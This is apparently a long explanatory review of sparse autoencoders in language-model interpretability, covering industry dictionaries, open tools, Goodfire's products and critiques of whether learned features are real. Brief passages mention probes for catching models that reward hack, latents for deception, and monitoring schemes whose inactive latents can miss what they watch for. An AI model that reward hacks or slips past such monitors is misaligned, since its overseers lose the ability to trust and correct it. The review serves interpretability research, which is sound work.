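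Dead latents became a serious problem as the dictionaries grew. They made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. Going from 4 to 34 million latents made the dictionary about eight times larger, but the number of live latents rose only about fourfold.

The most famous latent is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones include references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responds to the bridge in languages such as Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent at ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk for about a day to a similar version,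 "Golden Gate Claude", which brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration made SAEs easy to explain, but it was weaker evidence for them than it looked, because Turner and colleagues had already made GPT-2-XL talk about weddings by adding a simple difference between activations. The SAE method added two things: it didn't require anyone to choose the bridge in advance, and the edit worked on a much larger model.

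Two less famous latents are better evidence that the labels describe something the model uses. One activates on the names of computer functions that add numbers, including one that only calls another adding function. The researchers raised its activation to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum.

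The other latent responds to many kinds of programming error. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same typo in ordinary English. Claude invented an error message for correct code when the latent was turned up. When the latent was set to a strongly negative value and Claude was given faulty code, it gave the result the code would have produced without the bug.

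The researchers also tried to find directions for several concepts by subtracting activations, using the same few examples they had used to find the latents. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most did not steer the model as intended. But they limited this conclusion to cases with very few examples, and probes are normally trained on many more.

Much of the public interest concerned latents for deception, power-seeking and bioweapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these latents, since a model must represent lies to understand a novel. They also said they had not shown that any latent was useful for safety. They thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than their dictionaries contained. Finding all of them in every layer with the same methods would take more compute than training Claude did.

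### OpenAI trains a dictionary for GPT-4

OpenAI published its results a few weeks later, in June 2024. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They split the text into passages of 64 tokens, which they admit may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

The researchers started largely from Anthropic's work. They took their baseline SAE from *Towards Monosemanticity* and their definition of a dead latent from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One of their two ways of choosing how long to train followed a separate Anthropic note, which had applied a method from language-model training to SAEs. Their main changes were TopK and the measures against dead latents.

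OpenAI also measured how much a larger dictionary helps. With *n* latents, of which *k* are active at once, the team's formula for the share of variance missing from the reconstruction is

*L* = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

For *k* = 32, this gives about 0.36 with one million latents and 0.30 with 16 million. The second part is about 0.20 and does not depend on *n*, so if the trend held, even an infinitely large dictionary would miss about a fifth of the variance at that setting. The researchers suggest that some of the remainder may be unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction quality.

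OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and a website for browsing latents from GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. Outsiders could look at examples for the GPT-4 latents, but they could not run the GPT-4 SAE on new text because they had no access to the model's activations. Anthropic's work on Claude had the same limitation.

The project belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left before the paper appeared. Another manager supported the work after they left, according to the acknowledgements.

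### Google DeepMind improves the recipe and opens it up

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was working on SAEs before the Claude and GPT-4 results came out. In a progress update from early 2024, the team said its two main goals were to train SAEs on larger models and to understand the method better. It modelled the format on Anthropic's monthly updates and used the update partly to check Anthropic's suggestions.

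In January, Anthropic proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss term meant to revive dead latents. DeepMind's researchers found that it worked less well than resampling, an older Anthropic method that resets dead latents. Multiplying the new loss by the share of dead latents made it competitive, but they saw no strong reason to switch. They also tried several ideas from Anthropic's February update and adopted one, which changed a setting of the training algorithm.

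Gated SAEs followed in April 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Anthropic's design as the baseline and started with a one-layer model to make the comparison with *Towards Monosemanticity* as close as possible. They then moved to Pythia-2.8B and Google's open model Gemma-7B.

Gated SAEs can be converted to JumpReLU with a little algebra. The two calculations in a Gated SAE share the same direction *w* to save parameters. If *s* = *w*·*h*, the latent is active when *s* + *b*₁ is above zero, and its strength is *rs* + *b*₂, where *r* is positive. The latent is therefore active exactly when its strength is above *b*₂ − *rb*₁. For example, if *r* = 1, *b*₁ = −1.8 and *b*₂ = 0, the threshold is 1.8. The two calculations reduce to one with a threshold, which is what JumpReLU computes. The team published a direct way to train these thresholds in *Jumping Ahead* in July 2024.

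*Gemma Scope*, released that summer, applied JumpReLU to nearly the whole Gemma 2 family. Lieberum and colleagues argued that earlier large dictionaries were hard to build on because they usually covered one layer, often of a proprietary model. Their release covers the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. It also covers three layers each of the 27-billion-parameter model and the chat-tuned 9-billion-parameter model. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million latents.

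The release contains 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The main set has over 30 million latents, close to the number in Anthropic's largest dictionary, but they are spread across many parts of several models. Many of these latents probably overlap. The licence lets anyone reuse the SAEs, so researchers could study how a feature changes from layer to layer without training their own.

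Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat-tuned versions. The company said the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and training more than a trillion parameters.

### Why the method spread so quickly

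The first Gemma Scope came out less than a year after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The best-documented explanation for this quick spread is that the laboratories published instructions others could follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both started from Anthropic's design, and *Gemma Scope* credits both Anthropic and OpenAI for its way of setting the encoder's initial weights.

Ideas also moved back to Anthropic. Templeton and colleagues still used the L1 penalty on Claude and believed that shrinkage was significantly harming their SAEs. Their attempt at a fix had made latents harder to interpret, and they pointed to DeepMind's Gated SAEs as a more promising approach. Conjecture's case suggests that a good description could be enough for the method to spread, even without code. DeepMind's researchers tested what they read by replicating it, and they rejected most of it.

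Staff moves explain less of the spread. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the Pythia paper, was on Anthropic's author list by May 2024, and Leike joined Anthropic from OpenAI that month. Both moves were to Anthropic, so neither can explain how its competitors got the method. Nanda is a better candidate because he co-authored Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits and later led DeepMind's team. However, he had left Anthropic before it published any SAE results. He could have brought contacts and a style of research, but probably not a method for training SAEs.

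Informal contact is better documented. Bricken gave feedback on an earlier version of OpenAI's paper, as he had on Conjecture's report. Gao and colleagues also thank Cunningham, Chris Olah and Adly Templeton of Anthropic, along with Nanda and Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind, for discussions. Researchers at competing companies were evidently discussing the same technical problems as they worked on them.

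SAEs were feasible partly because they do not require retraining the language model. Researchers could record activations from the model that customers already used. Anthropic's earlier attempts to build models without superposition lacked this advantage, so they would have been of little help with Claude even if they had worked on small models. Linear probes also work on finished models and take far less compute, so this advantage does not explain why laboratories preferred SAEs.

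The preference probably had more to do with ambition. A probe finds one chosen property, while a dictionary seemed to offer a list of everything the model represented. Astral Codex Ten recalls excitement after the 2023 results and tens of millions of dollars going into the field. That hope was enough to justify large expenses. The compute used for Gemma Scope alone could have trained a very large number of probes.

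SAEs probably also spread because a research team could adopt them without persuading anyone else in the company to depend on them. A team can train and study an SAE on saved activations without slowing down the chatbot or changing its answers. The product is affected only if the company runs the SAE on live traffic or replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, which makes the model's predictions worse. None of the three laboratories gave this ease of adoption as a motive, so the explanation is an inference. Golden Gate Claude did put an SAE-based edit in front of users, but only as a brief demonstration.

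### Where the laboratories went next

A list of active latents does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Templeton and colleagues had begun to study this with a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They removed latents one at a time and measured the effect on the answer, Sacramento. The five with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers.

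The most active latents were often not the most important ones. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation, and just three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. A faster way of estimating each latent's influence on the answer identified eight of those ten. When the researchers asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. They admit the example was somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method found mostly latents for the input or the output and nothing useful in between.

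In March 2025 Anthropic extended this approach with circuit tracing, which follows influence through the whole model instead of one layer. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and help predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The researchers replace the MLPs with these predictions, add back the prediction errors, and graph how active latents affect each other and the next token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path through latents for Texas to the answer, Austin. Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

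Anthropic has also studied what a model can put into words about its internal states, and published a paper on these "verbalizable representations" in July 2026. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into text, and a second language model tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

OpenAI kept using SAEs for particular investigations, including a 2025 study of why training a model on narrow bad examples can make it misbehave more widely. But in November 2025 a team that included Leo Gao, the GPT-4 paper's lead author, described a different approach of training small transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Anthropic had also tried to build a model that was easier to interpret from the start, by limiting how many neurons could be active, but gave up on the idea in 2023. OpenAI instead limited how many connections each neuron could have. This approach requires training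 a new model, which is less convenient than studying an existing one.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved much of its effort away from SAEs in March 2025, after disappointing results on practical tasks. Nine months later, it released Gemma Scope 2, which was larger and more expensive than the original Gemma Scope.

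## Open dictionaries, shared software and startups

Outside researchers cannot run the dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4 on their own text, so they work on models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. They also need a dictionary for the model, software to load it, and a way to look up what each latent responds to. By early 2025, all three were available for free.

### Who supplied the parts

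EleutherAI, the research nonprofit behind the Pythia models, wrote Sparsify, a small library that trains TopK SAEs and roughly follows Gao and colleagues' recipe. The Gemma Scope team stored its activations, but Sparsify computes them during training and never saves them to disk, which suits a university group with little storage. SourcePulse's *sparsify by EleutherAI* lists a limitation of this approach: trying different settings takes longer because the language model has to process the text again.

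SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, can train new SAEs and load existing ones. In a short example in the documentation, Decode Research's *SAELens*, a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B turns an activation of 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 latents. The example uses random numbers as input, because the software accepts any list of the right length. This is convenient but allows mistakes. For example, activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 numbers, so an SAE trained on one model would run on the other without an error message and return meaningless latents.

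Besides Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope, researchers can use Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai. It contains 256 SAEs covering every layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. The team wanted to spare other groups from training the same dictionaries. The team also tested whether SAEs trained on the base model still worked on longer texts and on fine-tuned versions.

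Goodfire, an interpretability startup, released dictionaries for one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It first removed about 30% of the latents from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B dictionary. Some of these latents were dead and others were harmful. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the chat data used for training. A researcher who finds no latent for violent crime in the released dictionaries therefore can't conclude that the original versions had none.

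Most people who browse latents use Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in the summer of 2023. It began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls that he turned it into a role-playing game in which players explained neurons and a language model scored their explanations. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers. Since March 2025, anyone has been able to run a private copy of the site with their own model and SAEs.

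### From a sentence to a steered model

A researcher who wants to know how Gemma 2 2B represents cats can open Neuronpedia, choose the model and type "The vet said my cat needs her teeth cleaned." The site runs the model on the sentence, encodes the activations with an SAE and lists the latents that respond most strongly. Some may relate to medicine or family, and one is labeled "references to cats".

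She could also have searched the labels for "cats", which would have been quicker but might have missed a latent with a bad label. Or she could have browsed a map. PAIR, a Google team that makes tools for explaining AI, arranged 16,384 Gemma Scope latents so that related ones form clusters. Many of them concern programming, which the team thinks probably reflects the training data.

The latent's page lists the passages where it is most active, how often it is active, and the output tokens it promotes most. The label is plausible if the latent is active on one token in 5,000, but not if it is active on one in ten, because it would then have to respond to much more than cats.

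The passages on the page are the ones that activate the latent most strongly, so the researcher also tries new sentences. If the latent represents cats, "Our kitten sleeps all day" should activate it even though the word "cat" is missing, and "The hospital ordered a CAT scan" should not. If it activates on the scan sentence but not the kitten sentence, it probably represents a spelling. If it activates on both the kitten sentence and "The dog chased a squirrel", a better label might be "pets" or "animals".

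Finally, she asks the model about its weekend, once normally and once with the latent's direction added to the activations. Neuronpedia lets users choose the strength and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). If she uses the same seed both times, any difference between the answers must come from the edit. If the model mentions cats when she adds the direction at a moderate strength, but not when she adds a different latent's direction at the same strength, she has some evidence that the first direction affects what the model writes about cats.

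The session takes a few minutes and requires no programming. She can't learn from it whether this is the model's only latent for cats, or whether the model uses it when nobody is steering. If she wants to test a thousand sentences, she can load the same SAE in SAELens. The site's names help her find it. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* explains that GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, for example, means the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, in a dictionary by Joseph Bloom.

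### How much research use is there?

Lamsiyah and colleagues collected 199 records up to 12 October 2026 for their survey of SAEs in language processing, and kept 138 studies after removing duplicates and checking relevance. One is from 2023, 18 are from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. The researchers warn that these counts are "not a publication-growth curve", because their search concentrated on 2024 to 2026 and they dated each study by the version they cite. A 2024 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2025 therefore counts towards 2025.

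Nearly half of the studies (61 of 138) are mainly about SAEs themselves, covering either the design of dictionaries or methods for studying features. Only 17 are mainly about safety and alignment. Research on speech and multimodal models (those that also handle images or sound) grew fastest, from one study in 2025 to 11 in 2026.

SAEs are also well established at major conferences. The survey's bibliography includes at least nine papers from the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that name SAEs in their titles. This count would miss any papers that use SAEs without naming them in the title, and it doesn't measure the method's share of a conference that accepts thousands of papers.

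Download counts suggest that use has also grown outside published papers. Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* recorded 2,577 downloads of SAELens in one month in mid-2024, about two months after the first release. By April 2025 the monthly figure was 16,800, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*. Another tracker, depscope's *sae-lens*, recorded 18,241 downloads in one week in May 2026. At that rate, the monthly total would be close to 80,000, but the two trackers may count downloads differently.

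These download counts can overstate or understate the number of users. According to PyPI Stats, which tracks downloads of Python software, counts may include automated tests and copies made by mirror sites. Repeat installations by the same person also add to the total. In April 2025, a rival library called dictionary-learning had only 194 monthly downloads but 253 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 313 stars for SAELens. Many of its users probably copied the code directly from GitHub, which the download count doesn't include.

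The supply of dictionaries is easier to count than their use. Lin reported 11 models and more than 60 million latents and other concepts on Neuronpedia in March 2025. By October 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models, although it counts the base and chat versions of a model separately. Its search covered more than 50 million latents and vectors, a lower figure, probably because they were counted differently. The site listed 35 releases from suppliers including OpenAI, Alibaba and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Five were by David Chanin, one of the developers of SAELens, so a few people can produce many releases.

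A published dictionary may also attract little interest. In 2025 the Hugging Face page for EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders* showed 37 downloads for an SAE trained on a small DeepSeek model and 32 for a transcoder trained on the same model.

Neuronpedia has expanded beyond SAEs. On its blog, *The Residual Stream*, it announced natural language autoencoders in May 2026 and a collection of more than 36,000 attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part) in June. In November it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, returning to the site's original subject. Growth in the site's traffic or contents would therefore not necessarily mean that SAE use is growing.

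### Goodfire turns the method into a product

Goodfire hoped companies would pay for this kind of access to a model. Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box* announced its first funding in August 2024. Its founders were Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who came from a recruiting startup, and Tom McGrath, who had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. They promised tools to find faults in a model and correct them with less retraining and trial and error with prompts.

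A month later the company released a free preview, a chat window for Llama 3 8B that used an SAE. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the team chose an ordinary ReLU SAE because it worried about TopK and JumpReLU latents that were active too often. The training text mattered more than expected. An SAE trained on a million real chatbot conversations gave better latents for steering than one trained on web pages. Adding web pages to the chat data produced more varied latents, but more of them were dead and the rest seemed less suitable for steering.

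The preview also suggested which latents to change. For each token the model wrote, it subtracted the average logit of all possible tokens from that token's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability). It then used the gradient to estimate how much a small increase in each latent would raise this difference, summed the estimates over all the earlier tokens, and showed the user the latents with the highest totals. Goodfire had first used the token's log-probability, but a latent can raise that just by making other tokens less likely, which made the suggestions confusing.

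Users could set a latent anywhere between its highest recorded value and the negative of that value. Some latents steered the model reliably, while others that looked just as good had almost no effect. Goodfire guessed that the model spread some concepts over several layers, so an edit at layer 19 changed only part of the concept.

The team also found "echo" latents that responded to nearly the same text. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent them, since two latents with a value of 1 add the same penalty as one latent with a value of 2. Turning up one echo usually produced a behaviour, but users often had to turn down several to stop it. That is awkward for a company selling control over models, because customers are at least as likely to want to prevent a behaviour as to cause one.

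Goodfire's next product, Ember, let programmers access latents from their own software through an API. The dictionaries for the newer Llama models powered this service, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. In February 2026 the company added a notice to its page on the Llama 3 preview saying that it had deprecated the SAE demo and API. The notice does not name Ember but probably refers to it, since Ember was the company's SAE-based API.

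### Reading a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire has also shown that the method can run on a much larger open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Goodfire ran it on eight GPUs. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected 3 billion activations from one layer in one night.

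The software that runs such models made this difficult because, to save time, it joins text from unrelated requests into one long list and cuts long documents into pieces. Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program of this kind, to copy the residual stream just after the eight GPUs combined their results. The copy first went to a reserved area of GPU memory so that the model could keep running. Separate processes then moved it to ordinary memory, matched each activation to its document and position, and saved it to disk.

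Each group of eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten groups could process 3 billion tokens in about six hours. At 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example of a naive approach, the job would take 347 days. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

This part of the system produced training data for an SAE rather than monitoring live conversations. Goodfire prepared the texts beforehand and recorded activations only while the model read them, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text together but must write new ones one at a time.

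In a demonstration at South Park Commons, one of Goodfire's investors, users could turn the finished SAE's latents up or down while Kimi was writing out its reasoning. This is further than most open projects have gone with a model of this size. But the evidence is Goodfire's own account, which gives detailed figures for speed and none for how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. The training set was also smaller than any used for Gemma Scope, although the Gemma models are far smaller than Kimi. Goodfire calls the work an initial pass.

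### Investors, partners and customers

SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported a second funding round of $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors. PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* announced another $150 million in February 2026. Goodfire's three rounds total $207 million. This total reflects what investors expect interpretability to be worth, and part of the money will pay for research unrelated to SAEs.

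In the April 2025 announcement, Goodfire described Ember as its flagship platform and said it would develop it "in partnership with customers". It also mentioned planned work with leading model developers, but named neither the customers nor the developers. The only partner quoted was Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, who said that Goodfire's tools had helped his team extract new biological concepts from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. This is a real collaboration, though the quotation comes from a press release. It counts as research uptake because Hsu described scientific discovery, not a tool that runs every time someone uses Evo 2.

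Before the Llama 3 preview, Goodfire and Haize Labs, a company that looks for ways to make AI systems misbehave, tried using latents to find weaknesses in models. Goodfire presented this as a demonstration of what auditors might do. The closest case to production use is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that has used Goodfire's methods to detect personal data in live traffic.

By September 2026 Goodfire was selling a product called Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. The company's website had a pricing page and a form for requesting a demonstration, but these don't show who used Silico or for what. Goodfire had obtained a SOC 2 Type II certificate in May, after an outside audit of its data security. Business customers often require this certificate, which suggests that Goodfire expects to handle other companies' data.

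Like Neuronpedia, Goodfire no longer relies on one method. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for catching models that cheat on their tasks. A month later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that single neurons are much easier to interpret than most people in the field believe.

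## Whether the learned features are really in the model

An SAE returns a list of latents for any activation, whether or not the model represents anything that matches their labels. Low reconstruction error doesn't show that it does, because two different dictionaries may reconstruct the same activations equally well. This is especially important when an engineer treats an inactive latent as evidence that a concept is absent.

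### Why a silent latent proves little

Larger dictionaries break up general concepts such as punctuation into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose an engineer wants to know when a model is handling passwords, so she attaches an alarm to the one password latent in a small dictionary. Her company then switches to a larger dictionary with separate latents for passwords in computer code, in emails and in stories. She moves the alarm to the code latent, whose examples look the most convincing. If 1,000 conversations involve passwords, 600 in code, 300 in emails and 100 in stories, the alarm now misses 400.

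She can fix this by adding the other two latents, if she can find them. The dictionary doesn't list which latents belong together, and there may be a fourth for passwords in Hebrew.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A specific latent activates in place of a general one, so the general latent fails to activate on some cases that its label covers. Suppose a model has a feature for poisons in the direction (1, 0) and one for cyanide in the direction (0, 1). A text about arsenic gives the activation (1, 0), while one about cyanide gives (1, 1) because cyanide is also a poison.

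A dictionary with these two directions needs two latents for the cyanide text, each with a value of 1. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) needs only one, with a value of 1.41. Both rebuild the activation, but the second has a lower L0 (1 instead of 2) and a lower L1 penalty (1.41 instead of 2). Either penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, even though it doesn't match the model's features.

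In that dictionary, the latent labelled "poisons" is active on arsenic but inactive on cyanide. The model's activation still contains the information, and a linear probe with *w* = (1, 0) would give both texts the same score. Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If cyanide appears in 2% of the test texts about poisons, the latent catches the other 98% and looks excellent, but it never activates for a user who asks only about cyanide. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is missing.

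### Changing the random numbers

If a dictionary describes the model's own features, training it twice from different random starting weights should produce much the same dictionary. To test this, researchers can match each direction in one dictionary with the closest direction in the other and count the pairs above some cosine similarity. If 6,000 of 10,000 directions have a match, the other 4,000 depended on the starting weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including one by Paulo and Belrose, as evidence that SAEs are highly sensitive to their starting weights and training settings.

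A latent that appears in every run is more credible, but it may still be misleading. In the cyanide example, the penalty favours the same wrong dictionary whatever the starting weights, so many runs could produce a "poisons" latent with the same gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues also caution that recurrence alone doesn't confirm what a latent means.

In another test, researchers instead give a transformer language model random weights, run ordinary text through it and train an SAE on the activations. The model has learned nothing, so the latents can't represent anything it has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a comparison by Heap and others, where SAEs for random and trained models got similar overall scores in several settings.

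Latents can get good labels even in a random model, because each token's embedding stays in the residual stream. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" can get an excellent label, although it only detects a word in the text. Some latents in trained models surely do reflect learning, but a good average score doesn't show which ones.

### Searching for 3,200 invented features

In 2022, Conjecture's SAE recovered nearly all the invented directions, but there were only twice as many directions as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32, which is closer to the dictionaries people train in practice. They made about 20 directions active in each example. They also gave every SAE the advantage of having exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, though nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real model.

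When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions captured about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 features, where a feature counted as found if its true direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a direction in the dictionary.

Features in real models vary widely in how often they occur. In a second version of the test, the most common features could appear in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four types of SAE now had the same reconstruction score, capturing 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

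The test is hard because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere strongly with one another. By a rough calculation, about 40 inactive features would look as strong as a typical active one. Real features may also be related to one another in ways that random directions are not, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But TopK's success when all features were equally common shows that an SAE could find the correct solution, while three popular designs converged to a different one.

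### Training an SAE with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions in which some parameters were frozen or constrained. A Frozen Decoder SAE keeps its dictionary directions at their random starting values throughout training. A Frozen Encoder SAE keeps random encoder directions and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. A Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE can adjust its dictionary, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

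Most of the comparisons used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. If the usual measures really reward meaningful features, normal SAEs should have won easily. These are the main results:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a property from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
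| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The baselines are partly trained, however, so their results don't show that training achieves nothing. A Frozen Decoder SAE still learns when each latent should be active. A Soft-Frozen direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully random SAE in *Jumping Ahead* got much worse label scores than trained ones.

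### Four claims that can come apart

Some of the disagreement about SAEs comes from people defending different claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four:

- Recoverability: the SAE finds the structure it is supposed to find, where somebody has specified that structure.
- Semantic interpretability: a latent's description correctly predicts when the latent is active, or what it does to the output, and rules out similar descriptions.
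- Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation identifies a computation that the original model uses.
- Behavioural utility: the latent helps with a stated task.

TopK's 99.9% shows that features can be recoverable without being interpretable, since the invented directions had no meaning to describe. The "Tuesday" latent in a random model is easy to interpret, but the model has learned no computation for it to explain. A latent that tracks sentiment might be useful for sorting film reviews accurately, even if the language model computes sentiment in some other way.

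A successful edit can also give the wrong idea of how the model works. The survey describes a counterexample by Makelov and others, which can be illustrated with an activation of three numbers. The first number is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but raising it to 1 would make the model answer "positive". Editing the second number can therefore change the answer, even though the model normally gets its answer from the third.

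A researcher suspects that the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) represents sentiment. She takes a negative review, whose first two activations are (−1, 0), and replaces its component along that direction with the component from a positive review, whose first two activations are (1, 0). The edited pair is (0, 1). The answer flips to "positive", as she predicted, but because of the second activation, which the model never used before the edit.

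A failed edit isn't conclusive either. If the model computes the sentiment in two places, removing one may leave its output unchanged, even though the model normally uses both.

### How far better SAEs and successful edits answer the critics

Some newer designs target these faults. In a Matryoshka SAE, for example, "poisons" might be the only latent in the smallest dictionary, which has to reconstruct the cyanide activation (1, 1) alone. If the latent stays silent, the squared error there is 2. If it has a value of 1, the error falls to 1, so training favours absorption less. Yet Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of the features in the more realistic artificial test. Nesting slightly shifted the features they recovered towards those of middling frequency, but they missed some of the most common ones.

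TopK did better, perhaps partly because the researchers had set *k* to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an artificial-data experiment by Chen and others in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with *k* = 20 but only 23.4% with *k* = 50.

Edits to real models provide better support, particularly when they work in both directions. Turning up the programming-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model report an error that wasn't there, and turning it down made it miss a real one. Both results are hard to explain if the latent has nothing to do with how Claude represents faulty code. By the survey's standards, an edit with the predicted effect is moderate evidence about a mechanism. A stronger case would also include inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests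 for other ways the model could reach the same answer.

High scores on a standard editing benchmark are weaker evidence than a detailed case like this one, because the partly random SAEs did just as well on the benchmark.

Another reply is that an imperfect dictionary is still useful for finding leads. When a latent labelled "leaked exam answers" is active, an engineer can read the transcript to check the label. If the label is wrong, she loses an hour. When the latent is inactive, she has no flagged transcript to check, and the reason may be absorption rather than the absence of leaked answers. I think this reply justifies using SAEs for exploration, but not for any use that relies on an inactive latent to indicate safety. Tests on practical tasks are needed to show whether SAEs are better than simpler tools even at finding leads.

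### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Much of the original case for SAEs rested on the belief that single neurons are too mixed up to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for this belief, some of which he had helped produce. A 2020 paper he co-wrote described a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. SAEs later separated some of InceptionV1's mixed neurons into cleaner features, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes.

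Cammarata now believes that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

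Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing of unrelated meanings in a neuron comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which the neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages might conclude that the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

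His experiments with InceptionV1 are more persuasive than a new reading of one neuron. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. They did not mix unrelated concepts the most, as they should have if a shortage of space forced those concepts together.

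### What the 90% figure measures

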